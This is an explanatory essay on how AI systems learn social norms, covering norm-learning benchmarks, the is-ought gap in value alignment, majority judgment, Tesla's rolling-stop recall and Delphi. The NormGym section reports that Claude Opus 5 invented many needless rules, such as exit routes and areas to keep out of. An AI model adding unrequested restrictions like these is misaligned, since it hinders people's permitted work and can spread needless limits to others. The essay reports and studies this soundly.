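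Li and colleagues also trained model-free learners, each on one norm for a million steps. The better of two designs reached 12.7 per cent in the café. The simpler design completed every task when violations and collisions were not penalised, but it usually broke the norm. With penalties, it stood still on about 55 per cent of steps and seldom finished. The joint score requires the newcomer to finish the task as well because an agent can avoid breaking most norms by standing still.

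### What the models learn from

Li and colleagues tracked how the models' beliefs changed by having GPT-5.6 Sol compare each belief with the true norm at every step and score it from 1 to 7. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised for it.

The newcomer's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after it saw other agents comply. By contrast, most human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

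In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without penalty, but the model kept its belief until it was penalised itself at step 96. Even if it had thought that nine in ten violations go unpunished, the odds calculation from the lawn example shows that 173 unpunished moves should have divided the odds on its rule by about 80 million, assuming the moves were independent.

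Some caution about inferring a norm from compliance is reasonable, because most compliant moves, like walking round a lawn that nobody wants to cross, are weak evidence of one. But a good learner wouldn't ignore behaviour that breaks its own rule.

The test may exaggerate how much better models learn from their own penalties than from other agents' penalties. The newcomer's written memory covers its last ten steps and up to five older steps on which it was penalised. It records where the other agents were, but not whether they were penalised, which is shown only by a red cross in the current picture. To use another agent's penalty later, the model had to notice the cross and write it into its reasoning or belief at that moment. A version that recorded everyone's penalties in text would show how much of the gap comes from poor inference and how much from poor record-keeping.

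The final beliefs also contained many rules that the community didn't have. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's beliefs, 43 per cent were invented and another 29 per cent repeated its instructions. For a norm about a queue that bends left, it described the queue correctly, then added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian newcomer had the same weakness. Needless rules barely lower the joint score, because an agent that follows one loses nothing if it can still reach its goal. In a real building, a robot that avoided half the corridors for no reason would be a nuisance, and might be a worse one if it told newcomers to do the same.

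### Inferring the norm or copying the group

A model could score well by copying the other agents without working out which behaviour the norm requires. Li and colleagues tested for this with eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100 per cent. They gave each of the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after each move or always leaving by the same door. The model still scored 100 per cent on six norms but did worse on the other two, which forbade a particular door. In one of those, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

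This is decent evidence against pure copying, but the model had already mastered the eight norms. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion from a different test in *Reading the Room*. The two teams share two members, so the studies aren't fully independent.

In one test, a small language model joins two others to debate difficult exam questions. The group follows one of 48 arbitrary writing norms, such as including a star symbol or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others withhold their reasoning without explaining why. Seeing that reasoning improves the newcomer's answers, so it has a reason to learn the norm. A newcomer with only a memory of past debates mostly failed to do so, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet.

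Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that rewrites the newcomer's drafts to fit the norm. This helped, but compliance varied widely with the kind of norm. Newcomers complied about 61 per cent of the time when the norm was to insert a symbol or fixed phrase, but about 17 per cent of the time when it was to use a word an exact number of times. Small differences in wording could also have a large effect. With one rewriting model, the newcomer followed a norm of beginning messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but a norm of beginning them with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time.

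Next, the researchers gave individual members quirks that the group didn't enforce. The newcomer copied the quirks along with the norm, and the set-ups that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. Copying a star symbol is harmless, and it could be a sensible precaution for a newcomer who doesn't know which habit matters. So Wynn and colleagues made copying take up words needed for the answer, by limiting messages to 200 words and introducing quirks such as opening with a sonnet. Earlier research they cite found that preschool children copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback. The models kept copying, and with the strongest rewriting model, both answer accuracy and the rate of norm-following fell by more than half.

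One of the rewriting methods instructs the model to make the draft consistent with the patterns in earlier conversations, which include the quirks, so the model is likely to copy them. But two other methods, designed to focus on what the group refuses, also copied quirks, though less often.

The two studies may disagree because their sanctions carry different amounts of information. A red cross in NormGym marks one agent at the moment of one move, while a refusal in the debate applies to a whole message, and any feature of that message could have caused it. The models also differ, since Wynn and colleagues used mostly smaller ones for the rewriting. Running the same strong model through both tests would help separate these explanations, but nobody has done so yet.

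### Training on other norms

Practice might make models better at learning norms. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its joint success rate on those 17 was zero before training and 13.7 per cent after the most effective training, which combined choosing permitted moves with judging whether another agent's move would break the norm.

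Training on judgment alone raised the model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, on a test where guessing would give 50. But in the full simulation, where the model had to learn a norm for itself, its beliefs still hardly changed in response to what other agents did. A larger model might respond better, but Li and colleagues didn't try one.

### Familiar norms that nobody mentions

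In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow norms they probably already know. They built 550 simulated first-person scenes in which a model plans how to reach an everyday goal, such as fetching an object or crossing a road. Each scene allows both an acceptable and an unacceptable way to reach the goal, and the instructions don't mention the norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials overall but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. When the researchers stated the norm, compliance rose to 63.8 per cent.

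This resembles the gap in NormGym between knowing the rule and having to find it, but the cause is different, because the models in these scenes only had to notice that a familiar rule applied. Nobody demonstrated an unfamiliar one. A written description of the relevant objects and people, which mentioned no norm, raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6 to 67.1 per cent. General norms retrieved from a database raised it only to 24.5 per cent. The descriptions may have helped partly because a person had already picked out the details that mattered. A stated rule also works as an instruction, so some of the improvement from stating it may arise because models put the literal request first unless told otherwise.

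A robot could therefore fail at two separate points. It might know that people shouldn't enter private rooms and still walk into one because it didn't recognise the room as private. It might also notice everything the residents do and still not work out a rule specific to their building.

### How far the results carry over

In most respects NormGym is easier than a real community. There is only one norm to learn, it never changes, and every violation brings an immediate public penalty. The other agents are scripted, and all but one follow the norm without mistakes or disagreement. In the apartment building, a resident annoyed by the robot might say nothing at the time and complain to the caretaker a week later. The robot would then have to work out which of several hundred actions had caused the complaint. NormGym is harder than real life in one respect, because the newcomer can't ask anyone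 what the rule is.

Results on puzzles without any social element suggest that part of the difficulty is finding hidden rules of any kind. In *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026), a set of picture puzzles, stating the hidden rule raised models' accuracy from 12.2 to 51.1 per cent overall, and from 0 to 85.2 per cent on the puzzles that required inferring a rule from examples. In *Witness* (2026), where models discover a puzzle's rules by experimenting, the best of 18 models solved 24 per cent of the private test levels. Neither set of puzzles includes other agents to watch, so these results cannot explain why the models in NormGym learned more from their own penalties than from those of other agents.

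## Whether what most people do shows what ought to be done

Suppose the delivery robot has watched the apartment building for a year and has made no mistakes about what most residents do. It could go from that knowledge to action by a short argument:

- Most people here do A.
- Therefore, an agent here ought to do A.

The argument is invalid, because the premise can be true while the conclusion is false. If most residents shun a man who has done nothing to deserve it, it doesn't follow that the robot ought to shun him, or that it ought to be kind to him.

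In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained that writers on morals reason for a while about what is the case and then switch, without explanation, to what ought to be. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. In 2015, Daniel Singer proposed a version in which no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a "relevantly" normative conclusion. The qualification is needed because "most residents prop the door open" entails "either most residents prop the door open or the robot ought to sing". That conclusion contains an "ought" but gives the robot no reason to sing.

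### The charge against value alignment

Value alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals and standards that fit human ones. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argue that part of this work commits the naturalistic fallacy. G. E. Moore coined the phrase in 1903 for attempts to define "good" in terms of natural properties, but Kim and colleagues use it for any step from facts alone to an "ought". They call alignment mimetic when a machine imitates what people do, prefer or say, which would make it only as honest as the average person. They call alignment anchored when the machine's behaviour is tied to values such as honesty and fairness.

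Kim and colleagues discuss a robotic wheelchair, built by Johnson and Kuipers, that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. The pedestrians happened to behave well. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street, one that jostled its way through. They conclude that the wheelchair's good conduct depended on an ethical choice about where to train it.

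An engineer could reply by adding the premise that machines ought to have the values we observe in people. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they dispute the premise. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), they point out that most people cheat a little and that whole societies have practised slavery. If trainers remove the bad behaviour from the data, the machine's norms come from the trainers' principles rather than from observation. The 2018 paper argues that the premise is also self-defeating, since people don't want all the values they observe in each other. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) ask which facts could justify the premise, which raises the original problem again.

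Given these replies, the complaint against engineers is that they rely on an unstated premise that is false or undefended, not that they have made a mistake in logic. Few engineers can believe that facts alone entail duties. The 2021 paper nearly concedes this when it grants that learning from behaviour doesn't automatically involve the fallacy, particularly if ethical principles validate what the machine learns.

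Four premises with serious defenders might explain why, in some circumstances, what most people do bears on what an agent ought to do. They are narrower than the hopeless premise that machines should copy people in everything, and they appeal to coordination, evidence, agreement and fairness.

### Coordination

Lewis's account of convention suggests one such premise: if other people do A, and everyone's purposes are therefore best served when the next person does A too, then the next person ought to do A.

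On the stairs, the robot and a resident block each other if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Let $p$ be the share of residents who keep right. The robot passes freely with probability $p$ if it keeps right and $1-p$ if it keeps left, so keeping right is better whenever $p$ is above one half. If 90 per cent of residents keep right, the robot gets stuck in one meeting in ten by keeping right and nine in ten by keeping left. Here the majority's behaviour settles what the robot should do, although keeping right is no better in itself.

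The reason to follow a convention comes from what others are about to do, and their past behaviour matters only as a guide to that. On 3 September 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. A driver who relied on decades of Swedish habit that morning would have endangered others. Bicchieri (2023), in *Norm nudging and twisting preferences*, describes the media campaign that accompanied the new signs and road markings. The campaign had to change what all drivers expected of each other at the same moment.

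The best objection to the premise is that a convention can be bad for the people who follow it. The stairs might have a handrail on only one side, for example, and everyone would be better off if people going down kept to that side. Each resident who follows the existing convention helps to keep it going. But an agent who switches alone only blocks the stairs. It does better to conform while proposing a change, and to switch when the others do, as the Swedes did.

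That reply seems right for the stairs, but it fails where people coordinate in ways that harm others. When shopkeepers coordinate to fix prices, their customers pay more. "Everyone's purposes" therefore has to include the purposes of everyone the practice affects. Each resident may find it easier to shun the tenant when the others do, but the tenant's purposes count too, so the premise doesn't support shunning him.

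### Evidence from many judges

What a majority thinks can also be evidence of what is right. If many people judge that an action is right, perhaps it probably is, and an agent ought to do what is probably right. The mathematics behind this argument is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number $n$ of judges vote on it, and each judge is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

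$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

As the number of judges grows, $P_n$ rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below one half.

Adding judges makes a majority more reliable only if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If judges decide independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time with 11 judges and about 98 per cent with 101. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time with 11 judges and about 2 per cent with 101.

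Independence matters as much as competence. Suppose the eleven people take their opinions from three neighbours, in groups of four, four and three. The majority of eleven is then just the majority of three, which is right about 65 per cent of the time. (Machines with similar training raise the same problem, since their errors may coincide.)

The theorem is about judgments, but the robot mostly sees acts, and people don't always do what they judge right. Suppose the fire door ought to stay shut, and each of eleven residents has an 80 per cent chance of judging that it should. Shutting it is a nuisance, so only a quarter of those who think it should be shut actually shut it, and everyone else props it open. Each resident then has a 20 per cent chance of shutting the door. The majority would judge correctly about 99 per cent of the time but act correctly only about 1 per cent of the time.

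A robot that knew about the temptation could do better than just count how many residents shut the door. If the door didn't need to stay shut, and residents were equally good at judging that, only about 5 per cent would shut it. Suppose two residents shut the door and nine prop it open. The odds that it ought to stay shut then rise by a factor of $(0.20/0.05)^2\times(0.80/0.95)^9$, or about 3.4, even though most residents propped it open.

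A harder objection applies to moral questions in particular. If the residents all avoid a lift, someone can check whether it is faulty and so learn how reliable the residents are, but nobody can check moral answers in a similar way. To know that people are right about moral questions more than half the time, we need a way to tell which answers are right without relying on the majority, and if we have one, the majority's view adds less.

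Kim and colleagues give an example of a majority going wrong in the convention that revised Pennsylvania's constitution in 1837 and 1838, which voted by 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. If each of those 122 delegates had been right 60 per cent of the time, independently, the chance of so large a majority for the wrong answer would have been less than one in a million. At least one of those assumptions, the 60 per cent accuracy or the independence, was therefore badly false. The 2021 paper lists biases that could make them false in general, such as favouring one's own group and failing to notice wrongdoing from which one profits. These biases lead people with the same interests to make the same errors, so adding more such people doesn't cancel the errors out.

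A defender can answer that we can partly check whether a majority is reliable, even without knowing the right answer in advance. People deserve more trust if they know the facts, have nothing to gain and reached their views separately, and we can often tell when this is so. That supports a limited version of the premise. It doesn't do much to justify shunning the tenant if all his neighbours heard the same rumour, because they didn't reach their views separately.

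### Morality as agreement

The evidence premise assumes that a whole group can be wrong about what is right. On Gilbert Harman's view, a group's agreement is part of what makes an act right or wrong. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he argued that when we say someone morally ought to do something, we judge relative to an agreement about how to deal with one another. The agreement can be unstated, and it exists when each member intends to act in a certain way on the understanding that the others intend the same.

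Harman thought this explained an otherwise puzzling feature of common morality, that the duty not to harm people is much stronger than the duty to help them. Everyone gains from a rule against harm. The rich and strong would gain little from a demanding rule of mutual aid, and would have to do most of the helping. The groups therefore compromise on a strong rule against harm and a weak one about help.

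On this view an agent ought to do what its group has agreed to do, and common behaviour is evidence of the agreement but not proof. When residents prop the fire door open while insisting that it should stay shut, for example, it isn't clear what they intend. It also isn't clear that the robot is a party to any agreement. If agreements consist of shared intentions, they bind only agents that share those intentions, and a robot might have none.

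Reformers are the standard problem for relativism. Early opponents of slavery often lived in societies that accepted it. If a group's agreement determines what is wrong, those reformers seem to have been mistaken until enough people agreed with them. A relativist can reply that groups agree on general principles as well as particular practices, and that reformers often show that the two conflict. The one resident who greets the tenant could point out that her neighbours all object to punishing people who have done nothing. This reply explains how she could be right, but not how a reformer could be right in a group whose principles are as cruel as its practices.

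Groups also overlap. The residents belong to a building, a city and perhaps a church, and people in the city may expect them to show ordinary courtesy to a man whom their neighbours in the building expect them to snub. The relativist can say that these "oughts" don't contradict each other because each holds relative to its own group, just as a passenger can be moving relative to the platform and at rest relative to the train. But a robot outside the tenant's door with a parcel has to either deliver it or not, and knowing what each group's agreement requires doesn't tell the robot which group to follow.

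### Fairness and authority

H. L. A. Hart (1955) and John Rawls (1964) defended a principle of fair play, which holds that people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe it to the others to do their share. For example, a resident who lets her neighbours take in her parcels but never takes in theirs treats them unfairly. The neighbours' behaviour matters here because it burdens them and benefits her. Rawls also required that the scheme be just, so the principle gives nobody a duty to join in the shunning.

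Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fair play in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined that your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to run it, playing records and telling stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick thought you would not have to give up your day when your turn came, since people can't put you under an obligation by giving you something you didn't ask for. Defenders of fair play reply that accepting a benefit is different from merely receiving it. You received the broadcasts because you could hardly avoid hearing them, whereas a resident who asks her neighbours to take in a parcel has accepted their help.

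It is odd to say that a delivery robot accepts benefits, but the company that runs it benefits from the robot's use of the residents' lift and corridors. The duty would therefore fall on the company, which could meet it by having the robot wait its turn and stay out of the way.

Accepted authority supports the related premise that the robot ought to follow the house rules if the company promised to do so in return for access. That promise would apply however few residents obey, so it would be a reason to keep the fire door shut even though the residents' behaviour isn't. Fair play gives a weaker reason to shut the door, since hardly anyone else is bearing that burden.

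Authorities can also demand something wrong. The house committee might order the robot to stop delivering to the shunned tenant. The natural reply is that accepted authority has a limited scope, and that a promise to follow rules about doors and noise doesn't include a promise to mistreat someone. This seems correct, but it relies on a moral standard the committee didn't set.

| Premise | Keeping right on the stairs | Coffee at ten | The fire door | Shunning the tenant |
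|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Supports it | No support | No support for propping it open | No support, once his purposes count |
| Evidence | Suggests that it works | Suggests only that people are tired | Residents' opinions support shutting it | Weak support at best |
| Agreement | Supports it | No support | Unclear | Supports it for those who are party to it |
| Fairness or authority | Supports it | No support | Authority supports shutting it | No support |

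Only the agreement premise gives the shunning real support, and many people would take that as a reason to reject the premise. The other premises support acting like the majority only when the robot knows more than how many people act that way. It has to know that people are trying not to collide, that they judged separately, or that they made sacrifices from which it benefited.

### How people infer "right" from "common"

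Many people make the inference without any of these extra facts. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, reported nine experiments on whether an act's commonness affects how moral people judge it to be. Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) describes the design. Participants watched people play a public goods game, in which each player receives money and either keeps it or invests some of it for the group's benefit. The participants then judged how moral each choice was and whether it deserved a penalty. They always rated generous choices above selfish ones, but they judged both kinds more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players made them. Their willingness to pay to punish selfishness also depended on how common it was.

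Andreas Olsson, who led the research, said the idea that common behaviour is right confuses facts with values. This may be too harsh on the participants. In a public goods game, a player who contributes when nobody else does loses money and helps people who do nothing in return. By the principle of fair play, she owes less to partners who don't contribute, which gives some justification for judging selfishness more leniently when it is widespread. Rating generosity as more moral when it is common is harder to justify, since giving when few others do seems, if anything, more admirable.

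The pattern also appears in survey data. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses a survey in which more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes, for how frequent and how justified they were. People tended to rate the behaviours they thought more frequent as more justified. This correlation might arise partly because people who find tax cheating acceptable assume that many others do it.

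Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, distinguished people's own moral judgments from their beliefs about what others judge to be moral. Across six studies with 2,671 participants, they described acts such as cheating on a test, stealing a colleague's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. Some participants learned that 20 per cent of the people in the story did the act, and others that 80 per cent did. In five of the studies, participants rated each act before and after learning this, on scales from 0 to 100.

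The researchers pooled those five studies, using only the negative behaviours. The table shows how far ratings moved, in standard deviations. A change of 0.2 is usually considered small and one of 0.8 large.

| Rating | After learning that the act is common | After learning that it is uncommon |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
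| How moral the participant thinks it is | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely the participant is to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Participants concluded that others approved, but on average their own moral judgments hardly changed. The two largest effects don't show the is-ought fallacy, because people who infer approval from how common a behaviour is are inferring one fact from another. They may be mistaken, but they aren't making the error Hume described. Only the change in people's own judgments could be an instance of the fallacy.

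Those judgments varied with the type of act. When an act concerned fairness or a convention, such as keeping quiet in a library, participants rated it as more moral after learning that it was common and less moral after learning that it was uncommon. Their ratings of harmful acts fell slightly in both cases. This fits Bicchieri's view that people hold moral norms unconditionally.

In Bicchieri and Kuang's study, described earlier, the inference that a common behaviour was endorsed also depended on whether the behaviour was positive or negative. Bicchieri and colleagues have planned a replication with 200 Italians and predict that people will infer less approval from how common an act is when the act carries more guilt.

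Lindström and colleagues found a clearer effect on moral judgment than Deutchman and colleagues did, possibly because their methods differed. People who watch an unfamiliar game round by round have little to judge by except what the players do. Most people already have a view about stealing a colleague's lunch, and one statistic is unlikely to change it. Deutchman and colleagues also used online volunteers and asked them what they would do, so their results on intentions may not carry over to behaviour.

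### Training a machine on human judgments

A machine trained on people's moral judgments can learn this association between common and right, and how strongly it does so may depend on how the questions are worded. In the five studies by Deutchman and colleagues, the "common" and "uncommon" groups differed by 15 to 21 points when participants judged what others think is moral, but by only about 1 to 6 points when they gave their own judgments. A developer who asks raters whether most people would find an act acceptable is therefore likely to collect a good deal of information about how common the raters believe it is. Asking for raters' own judgments reduces this problem. It also avoids recording false beliefs about others in cases of pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately reject a norm that they think others accept.

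Hiring more raters doesn't remove an error they all share. If a slightly dishonest sales practice spreads and every rater becomes a little more tolerant of it, their average rating becomes more tolerant too. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't rule out this kind of error, because it applies to judges who err independently.

Developers could try to remove unwanted influences from the data, but they would have to decide which ones are unwanted. Kim and colleagues discuss the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers about whom a driverless car should save in an accident. If a culture gave less weight to the lives of an ethnic minority, a car that followed that culture's preferences would do so too. The website's designers left race and ethnicity out of the scenarios. Kim and colleagues regard this as an ethical choice that also made the record of people's values less accurate.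 Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, similarly argue that when a system learns from rewards, whoever decides which behaviour is "appropriate" is applying a moral theory, whether or not they state it.

Kim and colleagues propose using ethical principles to determine what must be true for an act to be permissible, and observation to help establish whether it is true. One of their principles is that an agent's reasons for acting must be consistent with the assumption that everyone with those reasons acts the same way. In their example, someone steals a watch from an open display because she wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security and she couldn't get away with it, so the theft violates the principle. What shops and customers would do is a factual question that data about people can help answer.

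The proposal avoids inferring what ought to be done from how many people do it, but its principles still have to be right. The generalisation test has a well-known difficulty with harmless plans. Suppose the robot uses the back stairs because they are empty. If every resident who wanted empty stairs did the same, the stairs would be full, so the plan appears to fail the test although it harms nobody. Describing the robot's reasons more carefully might solve this, but then the result depends heavily on who chooses the description.

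A trained system may also influence the behaviour it learned from. Bicchieri cites evidence that telling people corruption is both common and disapproved of can backfire, because learning that it is common makes it seem more acceptable, even to people who would otherwise have refrained. If someone asks a chatbot whether something is wrong and it replies that most people do it, the reply could have the same effect, even if it is accurate.

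## Human majorities as the source of norms

A machine can take its norms from what most people do or from what most people judge to be right, and the two can lead to opposite behaviour. Many drivers who roll through stop signs would say, if asked, that drivers ought to stop. A self-driving car would stop if it followed their opinions but not if it copied their driving.

### What drivers do at stop signs

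In January 2022, Tesla recalled the test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that drives the car while a person supervises. The recall was due to a "rolling stop" feature that let cars go through all-way stops, junctions where every driver has to stop, without stopping. The recall affected up to 53,822 vehicles, according to the US vehicle safety regulator (NHTSA, 2022).

Tesla's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have the feature switched on. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) an hour, in good visibility, with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less on every road into the junction. It also had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. The filing describes a feature that engineers designed, so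 the case shows what happened when a machine did something that many drivers do, but not that software picked up the habit from them.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 miles an hour and continued only if the way was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). But in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla called the feature a safety defect that might increase the risk of a collision. Most states require a full stop, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update, but a year later it had to recall all 362,758 vehicles with the system. The faults again included incomplete stops (Fortune, 2023).

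Musk's reply is a good argument for copying drivers, because stop signs exist to prevent collisions and stopping at an empty junction prevents none. But the car may fail to detect someone at a junction, and a full stop gives it more time to detect a cyclist it has missed. If each of the 53,822 cars made one rolling stop a day, they would make about 20 million a year, and an error that happened once in a million stops would happen about 20 times a year. Human drivers with the same error rate would do as much harm per stop, but a single design decision could prevent that harm only in the cars.

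Suppose a car learns from recordings of drivers at a stop sign, 80 per cent of whom roll through at 5 miles an hour while the rest stop. What it learns depends on how it copies them. If it picks the most common behaviour, it always rolls through. If it matches how often the drivers do each, it rolls through 80 per cent of the time. If it minimises the average squared difference between its speed and theirs, it always goes through at 4 miles an hour, which none of the drivers did.

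The recordings may also leave out what makes the behaviour fairly safe. A careful driver looks both ways before rolling through, but a record of speeds and positions doesn't show that. The trainers could keep only the recordings in which drivers stopped, but then, as Kim and colleagues argued, the norm would come from the trainers rather than the majority.

### What people judge: Delphi

The best-known attempt to learn norms from judgments is Delphi, a language model trained to predict how people would judge everyday situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). It labels "helping a friend" as good but "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad.

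The later paper *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi's training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank. The bank combines four existing datasets into 1.7 million pairs of situations and judgments. About 1.2 million pairs match a situation with a verdict of good, bad or discretionary and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Another 478,000 match a moral statement with a judgment of whether it is correct. The researchers produced many of these automatically, for example by turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and marking it as false. The data therefore contain fewer than 1.7 million separate human opinions.

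Delphi's answers matched those of the human raters in 92.8 per cent of situations outside its training data, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, which had no special training for the task. Its answers could also change with context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive. They say it predicts the judgments of particular people, mostly educated white Americans, and that they themselves don't necessarily endorse those judgments. They took the idea from John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for the patterns behind many people's judgments of particular cases.

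Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, reject this description. They accept that such a model can at best approximate what a certain population would have said at a certain time. But Delphi outputs "it's wrong", which is guidance on how to act, rather than "most of these raters would call this wrong". They also argue that training on pooled judgments treats the average view as the correct one. Averaging worked in a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox because someone could check the ox's actual weight.

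The first objection is strong against Delphi's wording but weaker against the model itself. The same model could instead output the percentage of raters who would disapprove, along with a description of who the raters were. This output would be descriptive, although some users would still treat it as advice. Disclaimers are a less effective remedy. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the website added one within days of its launch, after visitors easily prompted racist and sexist answers, and that terms and conditions soon followed.

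Talat and colleagues also object that the data mix moral judgments with other kinds. For example, Delphi labels it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is sensible health advice but not really a moral rule. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Delphi's developers as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, and that the model has difficulty with legal cases like this. A car trained on people's judgments instead of their behaviour would therefore not be guaranteed to stop at a red light.

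### Adding rules to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them overall, and with about 6 per cent of those that described people by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent.

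Some of the original 1.3 per cent may not have been prejudice, because "People from North Korea have the right to…" can be read as a claim about North Korean law, which may be false. The answer changed when the question was about how things should be rather than how they are, which is similar to the gap between descriptive and injunctive norms.

The team then made two corrected versions. For one, Delphi+, they paid people to correct the answers to 78,131 questions that the public had put to the website, many about race, gender or religion. Delphi+ disagreed with 0.7 per cent of the human rights statements, down from 1.3 per cent. The norms still came from a crowd, but the researchers chose which questions it answered.

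The second version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. It splits a situation into parts, rephrases it in several ways, and runs Delphi on each result. It combines these verdicts with verdicts from ten moral rules proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Where verdicts conflict, it searches for the overall answer that leaves the fewest conflicts. For instance, Delphi alone rates achieving a greater good as acceptable, but the hybrid rates "mass genocide for greater good" as wrong because the rule against killing and several of Delphi's own verdicts count against it.

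The hybrid did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on deliberately difficult questions and 2.0 per cent worse on the Norm Bank. The lower Norm Bank score doesn't necessarily mean that the hybrid's judgements were worse. The score measures agreement with the crowd, so a system that sometimes overrules the crowd will score lower even when the system is right.

### Voting on whom a car should spare

Delphi blends everyone's judgments during training. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) instead models each person separately and then combines the models. It uses about 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, the website about driverless cars in unavoidable accidents.

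The system describes each possible outcome as a list of numbers $x$, such as how many children, adults and animals would survive. It assumes that voter $i$ gives each feature a weight, and it estimates these weights $\beta_i$ from the voter's choices. With $N$ voters, it then averages the weights and chooses the outcome with the highest score:

$$\bar\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i,\qquad \text{choose the } x \text{ that maximises } \bar\beta\cdot x$$

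The researchers proved that, under their assumptions about voters, many ordinary voting rules would choose the same outcome. The car can therefore get an election's result without holding a vote in the second before a crash.

This approach handles disagreement more transparently than Delphi does, and anyone can inspect the weights. But its data come from visitors to a website about car crashes, who aren't a random sample of the people cars might hit.

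### Which people count

Drivers create the habit of rolling through stop signs, but pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the risk. The car should perhaps roll through if the relevant majority is the majority of drivers, but the answer may be different if it includes everyone who uses the junction.

Delphi has the same problem on a larger scale. It correctly labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, which many people there find offensive. Jiang and colleagues recommend collecting judgments from more cultures. That would help if the model tracked who made each judgment, but averaging judgments worldwide could make it less accurate about the customs of any one place.

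Having a machine adopt the norms of the people around it works well for greetings and table manners, but badly when most of those people are prejudiced. Talat and colleagues point out that in some parts of Europe most people hold hostile views of Roma. A developer could avoid learning those views by consulting a wider population, and would probably be right to, but would then be choosing that population on some basis other than majority opinion.

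### What gets into the records

Records of the right population can still be misleading if they leave out much of its ordinary behaviour. Suppose a fleet of cars saves every clip that includes hard braking and 2 per cent of the rest. In 1,000 trips through a junction, 50 drivers brake hard and 950 slow down smoothly. The fleet saves all 50 clips of hard braking and 19 of smooth slowing. Hard braking then makes up 72 per cent of the saved clips, although only 5 per cent of drivers did it.

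Collections of judgments can be lopsided in a similar way. Talat and colleagues found that all of Delphi's original source datasets took at least some of their situations from Reddit, and that several relied heavily on a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Few people post there about ordinary interactions that left everyone satisfied.

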